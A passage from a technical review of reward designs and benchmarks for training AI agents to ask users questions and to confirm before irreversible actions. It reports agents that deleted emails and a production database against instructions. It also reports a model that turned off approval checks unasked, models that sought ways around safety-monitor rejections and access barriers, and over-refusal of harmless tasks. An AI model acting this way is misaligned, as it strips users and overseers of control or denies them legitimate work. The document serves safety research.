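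The penalties therefore lower a rollout's score only when the agent has earned enough completion reward for them to reduce. A penalty in a failed rollout still shifts the baseline for the whole group, because the formula takes the group's mean and standard deviation from the unclipped totals, but it can't make that rollout score lower than another failure. The clipping may help explain the weaker effect on BrowseComp-Plus. Answers there are either right or wrong, and about three-quarters were wrong, so the penalties would have been clipped away in most rollouts. On SWE-Bench, the agent got partial credit for naming some of the right functions, which left more reward for the penalties to reduce.

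The four rollouts show that this reward would do little to keep an agent asking for permission. If the user can easily say whether anyone still needs the old tables, rollout A, which asks and finishes, earns 0.85, B earns 0.25, and C, which deletes without asking, earns 1.0. If the user has to check with a colleague first, the question counts as one that needs research. A then drops to 0.3 and B to 0, which is less than the 0.1 that D earns for a botched deletion. Sun and colleagues designed the effort penalty for questions that the agent could have answered itself, and it makes sense for those. But the most valuable check-ins can also require the user to find something out.

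### From simulated users to real ones

The trained agent's proactivity score on SWE-Bench ranged from 74.85 to 89.45 when other language models played the user. The simulated user both answers the agent's questions and rates the effort they take, so some of this spread may come from differences in how the models rate effort.

Sun and colleagues also asked 33 people with programming experience to work with three agents and rate them. The PPP agent's overall rating averaged 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, while the other two did so in 35%, and participants found the number of questions about right in 79% of cases. But it also asked more hard-to-answer questions than the other agents, and some participants complained of generic questions or of an agent that went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail. The study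 supports the training as a whole, but it doesn't show which term people liked, because it didn't include agents trained without the question term.

### Whether to ask and what to ask

Li and colleagues rewarded these two skills separately in CIGAsk. The ambiguity bonus of 0.3 depends on whether the model asks, and the information-gain reward depends on how much the user's reply helps. Their main test, PACIFIC, consists of questions about financial tables. For example, a user might ask for a company's operating loss without giving the year, when the table covers two years.

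The next table shows the effect of removing each term from the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

| Reward terms besides the answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | F1, all queries | F1, after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 | 0.768 |
| Ambiguity bonus only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 | 0.700 |
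| Information gain only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 | 0.733 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 | 0.657 |

The ambiguity bonus mostly determines whether the model asks, and the information-gain reward makes its questions more useful. An information-gain reward can't teach the model whether to ask on its own, because it neither rewards nor penalizes a rollout that contains no question. The model never asked before reinforcement learning. Training with the answer score alone taught it to ask, but only on about one ambiguous query in eleven.

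The model trained with the full reward still asked many needless questions. Only 16% of PACIFIC's queries are ambiguous. Out of 100 typical queries, the model would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and about 22 of the 84 clear ones, so roughly 60% of its questions would be needless. When Li and colleagues used the same reward to train a different base model, Gemma-2-9B, it asked about 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones. At those rates, less than 20% of its questions would be needless, so the choice of base model evidently matters a great deal.

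Changing the size of the bonus had no consistent effect. The model asked on 68.1% of ambiguous queries with a bonus of 0.1, 87.3% with 0.3 and 78.9% with 0.5. Each figure comes from one training run, so part of the variation may be chance. The gap between the first two rows of the table is uncertain for the same reason, but the drop from 87.3% to 17.1% is too large to dismiss as chance.

If the database request counted as ambiguous, then with a bonus of 0.3, A would earn 1.1, C 0.7 and B, the careful handback, 0.5. The bonus would have to exceed 0.4 for B to beat C. Question answering doesn't expose this problem, because the simulated user never replies that the model shouldn't answer.

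### Penalizing contact with the user

A reward for completing tasks can also make an agent rely on its user too much. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, first tried the simplest remedy, subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for every contact with the user. The penalty reduced both contact and performance, and none of the three penalty weights they tested improved both.

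Yao and colleagues use an unusual definition of involving the user, which covers only submitting an answer and getting feedback on it. Their agents play three games with a limited number of turns. In Function-Gym, the agent works out a hidden formula by trying inputs. In Telepathy-Gym, it identifies a secret object or person, and in Turtle-Gym, it uncovers the twist behind a short story. The agent asks yes-or-no questions in the last two games, but these count as interactions with the environment. The penalty for involving the user therefore discourages guessing and waiting for a correction, but not asking for information beforehand.

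Their alternative, BAO, replaced the penalty on every contact with two narrower penalties in the reinforcement learning reward. One applied whenever the agent submitted two answers in a row without gathering information in between. The other applied when a failed attempt ended before the agent had used its turns, usually because it had spent its token budget on thinking. Before reinforcement learning, the model also learned to imitate examples written by GPT-4o, in which an agent kept track of its hypotheses, revised them after contrary evidence, planned how to use its remaining turns and avoided repeating questions.

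The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter model. UserRL is an earlier method that trains on example transcripts and task rewards. "User share" is the percentage of the agent's actions that submitted an answer to the user.

| Training | Function-Gym, score | User share | Telepathy-Gym, score | User share | Turtle-Gym, score | User share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserRL | 52.6 | 37.6% | 65.9 | 42.5% | 5.9 | 76.2% |
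| BAO | 69.2 | 21.5% | 65.9 | 18.7% | 11.3 | 29.2% |
| BAO without the behavior examples | 47.4 | 24.8% | 56.1 | 14.5% | 11.5 | 33.6% |
| BAO without the narrower penalties | 71.8 | 37.6% | 56.1 | 52.9% | 8.1 | 87.0% |

BAO had a much lower user share than UserRL in every game and scored at least as well. Most of the reduction came from the penalties, since the user share rose sharply without them. But with the penalties and no behavior examples, BAO involved the user less than UserRL in Function-Gym and Telepathy-Gym but also scored lower. It did better on both measures only in Turtle-Gym.

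The original penalty may have failed partly because the models didn't know how to make progress without the user's feedback, which a better combination rule wouldn't have taught them. The narrower penalties are also added to the reward with fixed weights, and they still involve a mild trade-off. In Function-Gym, raising the penalty for consecutive answers tenfold, from 0.0005 to 0.005, lowered the user share from 24.2% to 20.6% and the score from 73.1 to 66.7.

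A penalty on consecutive contacts is useful for check-ins because it depends on what the agent did just before. Unlike Rajput and Vogelstein's multiplier, it would not penalize a single request for permission. It could still penalize an agent that asks for permission and, after hearing the answer, has good reason to ask something else.

### A benchmark with hidden gaps

The experiments so far mostly put the ambiguity in the opening request, but an agent often finds out only later that something is missing. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks built around such discoveries, half in software engineering and half involving database queries. Human annotators hid three to five pieces of necessary information, called *blockers*, in each task. Some blockers are missing details, as when a query has to count "quick pit stops" but nothing defines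 "quick". Others are ambiguous or contradictory instructions.

The agent can ask questions through a tool named ask_human. If a language model judges that a question targets one of the blockers, the tool returns the hidden information. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The agent can find most blockers only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 11% of the blockers when it had the task descriptions but no access to the databases, and 61% when it could explore them.

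Trinh and colleagues measure questioning with a score called Ask-F1:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%. The simple average of the two is 44%, but the agent's Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent can't get a high Ask-F1 by asking many unnecessary questions, or by asking one excellent question and ignoring the other blockers.

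The table shows the main results from April 2026. "Solved" means that at least one of three attempts succeeded. Results are given first with all the hidden information supplied, then with the agent having to ask for it.

| Model | Database: solved, all information | Solved, must ask | Ask-F1 | Software: solved, all information | Solved, must ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
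| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

All four models could do most of the tasks once they had the necessary information, but they seldom obtained it. The GPT models asked few questions and resolved at most 27% of the blockers. In 8 of the 20 database failures where Claude had the question tool and either pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it detected that its work was wrong but submitted it anyway. Lu and colleagues' model similarly detected that a phone number was missing and then invented one.

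These models are no longer current. A fuller version of the results includes GPT-5.5, which reached an Ask-F1 of 53% across both domains and solved 29% of the tasks. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Muse Wonder 1.0 now leads with 79.67, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 with 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra with 65.32. The leaderboard may not use the same measure as the table, but its scores suggest that recent models ask much better questions than those of early 2026.

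HiL-Bench doesn't test whether agents ask for permission, because its designers kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without asking questions. On these tasks, asking good questions always helps the agent finish. An agent could therefore get a perfect score and still delete a database without checking with the user.

### Training on questions without a completion reward

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B separately on 120 tasks from each domain. The reward did not include a score for completing the task. The agent earned 0.3 for each question that targeted an unresolved blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found, provided it had found at least one. This last condition, which Trinh and colleagues present as a gate against agents that never ask, has no effect because an agent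 that finds no blockers has a share of zero anyway.

This reward strongly favors asking. In a task with four blockers, a question that finds one adds 0.3 for the question and 0.25 for the added coverage, while a question that misses subtracts 0.1. Asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of hitting a blocker is above about 15%. An agent that found all four blockers but also asked 20 questions that found nothing would still get 0.2, more than the zero it would get by asking nothing.

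Training improved precision and recall on 30 held-out tasks in each domain, and the agent also solved more of them. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues take the transfer as evidence that the model learned a general ability to notice uncertainty it can't resolve. The gain in precision within each domain suggests that it learned more than to ask often. But every task in both domains contained several blockers and used the same question tool, so a general habit of asking would also have transferred. The model also couldn't learn from these tasks when no questions are needed.

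In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) also left completion out of the reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 25,000 synthetic dialogues about bookings, such as for restaurants, hotels or trains. One part of the reward depended on whether the model reasoned and then asked a question in the required format. For the other part, a language model graded the question on qualities such as relevance and specificity.

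| Method | Tasks completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 25.63% | 8.12 |
| Imitating example dialogues | 28.78% | 7.32 |
| Preference training | 45.73% | 5.92 |
| SpeakRL | 46.17% | 5.82 |

The conversations became shorter even though the reward did not penalize needless questions, presumably because a good early question prevented later misunderstandings. However, preference training did almost as well. It used pairs of dialogues with the same goal, one that succeeded after a clarifying question and one that failed without it. The difference between the two methods is far smaller than the variation between repeated tests, so contrasting asking with not asking seems to matter more than which training method is used.

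SpeakRL's format reward also contains a hidden bonus for asking, because a turn gets full marks only if it includes a question and partial marks if it includes only reasoning. The bonus did no visible harm in these dialogues, which were built around points where a question was needed. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward could encourage excessive questions in other settings. They also note that the training and test data come from the same set of dialogues, which may make the results look better than they would elsewhere.

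### A separate model for asking

A developer can also separate the models instead of the rewards. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, left the agent unchanged and trained a second model with 1.7 billion parameters, the *clarifier*, to decide whether to ask the user a question. Its reward was how much the user's reply raised the predicted probability of the user's true goal, and it earned zero if it didn't ask. The clarifier was never rewarded for completing the task, so a completion reward couldn't train it to ask less.

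They tested it on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with five different agents. The average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 0.3 extra steps per task. With one of these agents, Qwen3-8B, they also compared rewards for the clarifier:

| Clarifier | Success rate | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on grades from a judging model | 13.2% | 2.9 |
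| Trained on the final probability of the goal, not the increase | 12.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained on information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |

Only the information-gain reward helped. Rewarding questions that a judging model liked made the agent less successful than having no clarifier at all, whereas SpeakRL did well with a similar reward. The tasks and models differ too much for us to say why, but a reward for asking that works in one setting can evidently lower success in another. Even with the user's full intentions from the start, Qwen3-8B succeeded on only 18% of tasks, so the possible gain from better information was small, and the trained clarifier achieved almost all of it.

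The clarifier wouldn't protect the database, because it runs only after the agent has used a tool and received the result, when the tables would already be gone. A developer could run it before each tool call, but would also have to change its reward, since asking whether to go ahead may reveal little about the user's goal.

### Experiments that change only the combination rule

A direct test of separation would train the same agent several times with the same completion and check-in scorers, changing only the rule that combines their scores. No published study appears to do this for questions to users. Sun and colleagues always add their reward terms. Rajput and Vogelstein vary the question budget, which changes the weight on questions but not the rule. Li and colleagues normalize the information-gain reward separately, but add the ambiguity bonus to the answer score before normalizing.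 They don't test a version that treats all three alike.

The closest comparison for asking is between separate and combined action labels. *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent with a reward for choosing the right kind of action, such as answering or asking for clarification. It reports that accuracy on clarification was 3.67% without this reward, 78.35% with the reward and combined labels, and 83.19% with the reward and separate labels. Separating the labels therefore accounted for about 5 points of the total gain of about 80.

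Studies of other behaviors do isolate the effect of the rule for combining rewards. *Trust Your Memory* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to control smart-home devices using what it remembered about the user. Its reward multiplied several scores, so failing on one could cancel out the rest. Adding the scores instead lowered overall accuracy by 4.62%, with the same training data and number of steps. The comparisons of GRPO, GDPO and PAPO in the previous section also kept the rewards fixed, and changing the rule sometimes changed accuracy by several points and sometimes hardly at all.

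When Verma replaced the search agent's gradual gate with one of constant weight, the agent did worse than with any other reward structure tested, including a plain sum of the rewards. Verma concludes that the timing of the behavior rewards matters more than the size of the penalties. Nobody has yet measured the effect of either on an agent that asks users questions.

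## Confirmation before actions that are hard to undo

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to her email inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails anyway. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she ordered it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

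The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, attributes the failure to the size of the real inbox and mentions "compaction", in which an agent shortens its earlier context to make room for more. If compaction removed Yue's instruction, training the agent to obey such instructions would not have saved her emails. The agent would have needed to ask before a mass deletion without being told to.

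Asking the user to confirm an action that is hard to undo prevents damage but, unlike asking for missing information, rarely helps the agent finish the task. The closest training experiments teach agents to refuse rather than ask for confirmation, and one of them uses a single judge instead of separate scorers for helpfulness and safety.

### One judge for the whole rollout

A developer can have a judging model pick the better of two complete rollouts of the same task. The judge weighs completion and safety in each comparison, so nobody has to choose a rule for combining their scores. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*. In their method, MOSAIC, the agent makes a plan, writes a safety check if it sees a need for one, and then calls a tool, refuses or gives its final answer.

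The policy produces four rollouts per task, and GPT-4o compares them in pairs. A rollout earns 1 point for each win and half a point for each tie, so its alignment reward runs from 0 to 3. The full reward is:

reward = alignment reward + format reward − length penalty

The format reward, from 0 to 2, covers only syntax, such as correctly formed tool calls.

Suppose an attacker has planted an instruction to open a supplier's confidential records. One rollout refuses immediately, while another opens the records and then stops. A score based only on how a rollout ends could treat them alike, because the agent stops in both. The judge reads every step, so it can rank the early refusal higher, and its prompt includes the guidance that an agent should refuse a harmful task "straight away". A scorer that reads one rollout at a time could also penalize the late stop, but someone would have to decide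 by how much.

If the judge ranks the four database rollouts in the desired order, they earn 3, 2, 1 and 0. Leaving aside format and length, GRPO gives advantages of +1.34 to A, +0.45 to B, −0.45 to C and −1.34 to D. Training then encourages the careful handback and discourages the unasked deletion, without anyone having to set a weight. But if the judge prefers C to B, their advantages swap.

The judge's prompt makes that reversal likely. It contains instructions that an agent should not refuse a benign task and that borderline cases should favor helpful completion over refusal. A database cleanup is an ordinary request, so returning it to the user could look like a needless refusal. The prompt contains nothing about asking the user. Agarwal and colleagues write that the agent can pause for clarification, but its formal set of actions contains only tool calls, refusals and final answers,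 so a question to the user would end the rollout.

Comparing rollouts within a group also can't show that all of them were bad. The four alignment rewards always add up to 6, so if all four rollouts delete the tables without asking, the one that does it most neatly can still earn 3 points and a positive advantage. A gate that gave zero to any rollout that didn't check in with the user would reinforce none of them.

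The judge can also be inconsistent. In one training example, a user asked for a summary of research on sound therapy. The judge ranked a rollout that read a relevant file above one that refused, and ranked the refusal above a general answer, but scored the file-based answer and the general answer as a tie. The refusal earned 2 of the 3 possible points even though the request seems harmless. In one training run, the judge chose the first rollout about 60% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues randomize the order, which removes the bias on average but leaves noise in individual comparisons.

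### Results for three models

Agarwal and colleagues trained on Agent-SafetyBench, which has about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments, and tested on other benchmarks, including AgentHarm and Agent Security Bench. AgentHarm pairs malicious tasks with similar harmless ones. In Agent Security Bench, malicious instructions appear in the user's prompt or a tool's output. The table shows results before and after training.

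| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Phi-4 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm: harmful tasks refused | 74% → 87% | 86% → 89% | 94% → 88% |
| AgentHarm: average harm score | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.09 |
| AgentHarm: harmless tasks refused | 13% → 15% | 13% → 23% | 43% → 19% |
| Security Bench: attacks in the prompt that succeeded | 55% → 42% | 46% → 29% | 19% → 28% |
| Security Bench: harmless tasks completed | 90% → 84% | 44% → 85% | 78% → 91% |

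Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the method adapts to each model by correcting its main weakness. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the judge moved all three models toward the same balance between safety and completion. The models refused 74–94% of harmful tasks before training and 87–89% after. Refusals of harmless tasks went from 13–43% to 15–23%. If so, the judge's prompt sets the balance, and a developer who wanted a different one would have to reword the prompt and retrain to see the effect.

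Giving a model an explicit way to stop can make it refuse far more harmful tasks, even without training. GPT-4o refused none of the harmful tasks in its ordinary setup and 92% of them once it had the safety check and a refusal tool. Its refusals of harmless tasks also rose, from zero to 19%. GPT-5 changed in much the same way.

There is little sign that the training taught agents to ask users questions. In one category of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, the tasks leave out information that the agent should request from the user. Qwen2.5's accuracy on these tasks rose only from 12% to 14%, while its accuracy on the basic tasks rose from 21% to 28.5%.

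### Comparisons against single scores

To test whether comparisons were necessary, Agarwal and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 with a judge that evaluated one rollout at a time. They trained a third version with comparisons but without the separate safety check.

| Measure | Comparisons | One rollout at a time | No safety check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused | 87% | 79% | 59% |
| Average harm score | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
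| Harmless tasks refused | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| Attacks in the prompt that succeeded | 42% | 51% | 49% |
| Attacks in tool output that succeeded | 33% | 44% | 24% |
| Security Bench: harmless tasks completed | 84% | 89% | 94% |

Comparisons produced a safer model than single scores did. Part of the difference is general caution, since the model also refused more harmless tasks and completed fewer of them. Removing the safety check sharply cut refusals of harmful tasks. Agarwal and colleagues write that it also made attacks more successful, but their figures show this only for attacks in the prompt, while attacks hidden in tool output succeeded less often.

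The paper argues that a single score can't capture when an unsafe action happened. Its experiment doesn't establish this, because the judge for single rollouts could answer only "appropriate" or "inappropriate". An early refusal and a late stop get the same reward if both count as appropriate, but a graded score could have told them apart. The experiment is good evidence that rankings beat a pass/fail label, but it doesn't compare one judge with separate scorers for completion and safety.

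### Whether a length penalty discourages check-ins

The length penalty applies to each turn. With L as the number of tokens in the turn, it is:

penalty = max(0, (L − 400) / 400)

A question to the user is usually far shorter than 400 tokens and takes up its own turn, so this penalty wouldn't apply to it. A penalty on the length of the whole rollout, or on the number of turns, would lower the reward for every check-in.

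The greater risk is that the length penalty will discourage the reasoning that leads an agent to ask. An 800-token turn loses one point, the same amount the judge awards for a win. If the agent in rollout B needed that many tokens to work out that a colleague might be using the tables, the penalty would cancel B's one-point lead over C.

Qwen3 was the only one of the three models that averaged more than 400 tokens per turn before training. On harmful tasks, its turns shrank from 983 tokens to 258, and its explicit safety checks fell from 88 tokens to zero. Qwen2.5, whose turns were already short, began to write longer checks. Agarwal and colleagues think Qwen3's checks disappeared because of its rigid style of reasoning. The penalty is another plausible cause, and telling the two apart would require training Qwen3 without the penalty.

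Without the checks, Qwen3 refused no fewer harmful tasks but more harmless ones, as one might expect of a model that had stopped examining each case. A developer could reduce the risk by leaving safety reasoning out of the token count, although the policy might then move its other reasoning into the safety reasoning to avoid the penalty.

### Recording success, damage and refusal separately

An agent often can't tell from the request whether an action is permissible. A coding agent working in a test environment deleted the production database of the software company PocketOS. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* recounts that the agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting some cloud storage, which turned out to hold live data. The hosting service allowed the deletion without confirmation. The agent was told not to run destructive commands unless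 explicitly asked, according to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*, built a benchmark around facts that emerge during the work. They wrote 1,000 families of tasks, each with four versions that share the same tools and workflow:

- ordinary work that the agent has permission to do
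- work that looks risky but is authorized, for instance because it runs in an isolated test environment
- work that looks routine but includes a forbidden step
- openly harmful work

An agent that reacts to alarming words will fail the second version, and one that assumes permission will fail the third. Because the versions require similar skills, a failure on only one is more likely to come from poor judgment than from a lack of skill.

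The benchmark's formal setup keeps three records for each rollout: whether the agent completed the authorized task, whether it proposed or caused a forbidden side effect, and whether it refused too much. Over-refusal counts only if an authorized task failed and the agent stopped, or avoided a necessary step, when a safe way forward existed. A plain mistake doesn't count. Yang and colleagues state the goal as a constraint:

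maximize average success on authorized tasks, subject to rate of forbidden side effects ≤ ε

Here ε is the highest acceptable rate. This limit resembles the one in Safe RLHF, but it counts violations instead of averaging a cost, so very safe rollouts can't offset a deletion in another rollout. Yang and colleagues add that over-refusal should not become a second reward traded off against success. An agent that refuses authorized work already gets no credit for completing it, and the separate record of over-refusals shows why.

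Testing the database agent on two versions of its task would show a developer which mistake to correct. In one version, a file shows that nobody uses the old tables. In the other, a log shows a colleague using them. An agent that always deletes the tables, as in rollout C, succeeds in the first version but causes a forbidden side effect in the second. An agent that always hands the task back over-refuses in the first version and is right in the second.

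One judging model rates how well the agent handled the task, and another rates the safety of its tool calls. The table gives results for 7 of the 17 systems tested.

| System | Risky-looking authorized tasks completed | Safe on routine-looking forbidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| OpenClaw running GPT-5.5 | 36.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
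| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, uncensored version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

A plain average of the two columns would put the uncensored model at 78.3%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 70.2% and GPT-5.5 at 64.1%, even though it acted unsafely on a third of the forbidden tasks. OpenClaw, the software that deleted Yue's emails, was safe on nearly all the forbidden tasks. This is consistent with her experience, because each test ran in a fresh session and her agent may have failed because it lost an old instruction.

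These results show whether the agent stops, not whether it checks with the user first. The agent can call tools, give a final answer or stop, and no user is there to approve anything. An agent that ended an authorized task by asking for confirmation would fail it, so some of the low completion figures could come from requests that a real user would have approved.

Agents can complete more authorized tasks while remaining safe on forbidden ones. Yang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to revise an agent's reasoning just before each action, using examples that corrected both unsafe steps and needless refusals. With this reviser, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the risky-looking authorized tasks, and its safety on the forbidden ones stayed at 99.5%. An untrained reviser raised completion to 46.7% but lowered safety to 87.6%. Across ten systems, the trained reviser added an average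 of 18.2 points to completion and 5.4 to safety. However, GPT-5.5's safety over all four versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%.

The case for separate records is therefore strong for evaluation but only indirect for training, since Yang and colleagues didn't use the records as rewards. Agarwal and colleagues also report harm, refusals and completion separately, although a single judge produced their alignment reward.

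### What developers publish about confirmation

Companies that sell agents also train them to ask before consequential actions. The most detailed recent figures are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI trained Astra to take care with such actions and to follow a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when to pause for approval, such as before making purchases or sending certain messages. It then tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, where every task could be completed safely. The table shows how often each model caused an unintended outcome, with and without the policy in its instructions.

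| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized external message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

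The policy more than halved the overall rate for Sol, the older model, but made little difference to Astra's. Even without the policy, Astra's rate was lower than Sol's was with it. Astra seems to have learned much of the caution that Sol needed instructions for. OpenAI also reported in its launch announcement that Astra produced unintended outcomes 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on an internal OpenAI benchmark for computer use.

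These rates measure damage, not how often the agent asked for confirmation when it should have or when it didn't need to. An agent that did nothing would score zero on every row. Anthropic's figures on why Claude Code stops are closer to a confirmation rate, but they don't show how many necessary requests it skipped.

Two of OpenAI's tests begin just after something has blocked the agent, which is similar to B's position after the user's reply. In one, a second model has rejected a command as unsafe. Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. In the other, the agent meets a barrier such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so the results are some evidence that the restraint carries over to new situations.

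Failures persist in more ordinary work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and found 34 cases of serious misalignment with Astra and 73 with Sol. In one of the Astra cases, a user asked for an automated helper to fix failing code checks, and Astra turned off per-action approval for the helper without asking the user. OpenAI says misalignment in coding generally comes from being too eager to finish and assuming that whatever isn't clearly forbidden is allowed. A completion reward that outweighed the reward for checking in would produce the same pattern, but OpenAI doesn't trace the behavior to any part of its training.

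OpenAI states that training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions, but the card doesn't specify how large the penalty is, whether a separate scorer assigns it, or how it combines with the reward for finishing. OpenAI published its reward formula for GPT-5's safe completions, but the card gives no equivalent for confirmation. Astra's low rates therefore show that a developer can train a capable agent to cause less damage, but not whether separate rewards contributed.

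The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra tried to ask the user for permission 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning noted that the messages were automated. A scorer that gave credit just for asking would reward these rollouts, so the scorer also has to check that the agent waited for a person to answer.

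## When the check-in scorer is wrong, gamed or never triggered

A check-in scorer that overlooks such details will sometimes give a bad rollout a good score. Even a careful scorer has weaknesses that an agent can learn to exploit, and it has no check-ins to reward if the agent never asks. No combination rule prevents these failures, but they do more damage under some rules than under others.

### A single wrong score

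Suppose the scorer gives rollout C, in which the agent deletes without asking, a check-in score of 0.2 instead of 0.1. The table shows the effect under three rules. The last two columns give the check-in score C would need to beat the rollouts that ask.

| Rule | A | B | C, scored 0.1 | C, scored 0.2 | C needs to beat B | C needs to beat A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2's gate, untagged | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
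| Product | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Weighted sum, w = 2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The scoring error does the most damage under the gate. C's score of 0.2 is above the gate's threshold of 0.15, so C keeps its full completion score and ranks first, and the group's rewards are the same as under the completion reward alone. Under the product, C's reward is slightly higher than B's but far below A's, and GRPO still gives C a negative advantage. The weighted sum keeps the desired order, but only because w is so high. At w = 0.5, C ranks above B even without a scoring error.

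A small scoring error can change a gate's result only when the true score is near the threshold, and C's true score is very close to 0.15. If the gate gave zero to every rollout scoring below 0.5, it would take as large an error for C to overtake B as it does under the weighted sum.

If the scorer makes this mistake only sometimes, the comparison depends on C's average reward. Under Llama 2's gate, that average exceeds B's reward once the scorer lets through more than one in nine such rollouts, and A's once it lets through more than seven in nine. Llama 2's threshold missed about 45% of unsafe replies. At that rate C would average about 0.51, well above the careful handback.

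A high weight on the check-in score can reward the wrong behavior when the scorer makes the opposite mistake and overrates needless questions. Suppose an easy task needs no check-in, but the scorer gives 0.9 to an agent that asks a question and hands the task back, and only 0.4 to one that finishes it. If their completion scores are 0.2 and 1.0, the weighted sum favors handing back, 2.0 to 1.8. The product favors finishing, 0.40 to 0.18, and so does the gate, 1.0 to 0.2. The choice of rule should therefore depend on which mistake the scorer makes more often, which a developer can measure on labeled rollouts before training.

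### When a higher score stops meaning better behavior

Random scoring errors partly average out over many rollouts. But training reinforces outputs that score well, including those the scorer overrates. The result is *over-optimization*, in which behavior gets worse as the score rises past a certain point.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call this the *proxy point* and study how it changes when training combines two rewards. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as informing or asking. Instead of human ratings, they used an average of other measures of text quality and diversity.

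They first trained on each reward alone. Each time, quality rose and then fell, and they took the score at which it peaked as that reward's proxy point. They then fitted a surface of quality against both scores. The surface did not peak where the two proxy points meet, which they attribute to the correlation between the rewards. How far one reward can safely be pushed therefore depends on the level of the other.

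To stop at the peak, they set the two scores there as targets and gave each reward a Lagrange multiplier. The most successful version kept the policy as close as possible to the starting model while holding each reward at its target. Its multipliers could become negative, so the policy was penalized when a reward overshot its target, whereas Safe RLHF's multiplier cannot fall below zero.

This version beat PPO with tuned fixed weights and held up better when training ran three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results, and the joint targets worked better than the two separate proxy points. Finding the joint targets took ten training runs and repeated access to the quality measure, although one variant searched for them during a single run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the method to a single learned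 reward model, so it doesn't test how rewards interact.

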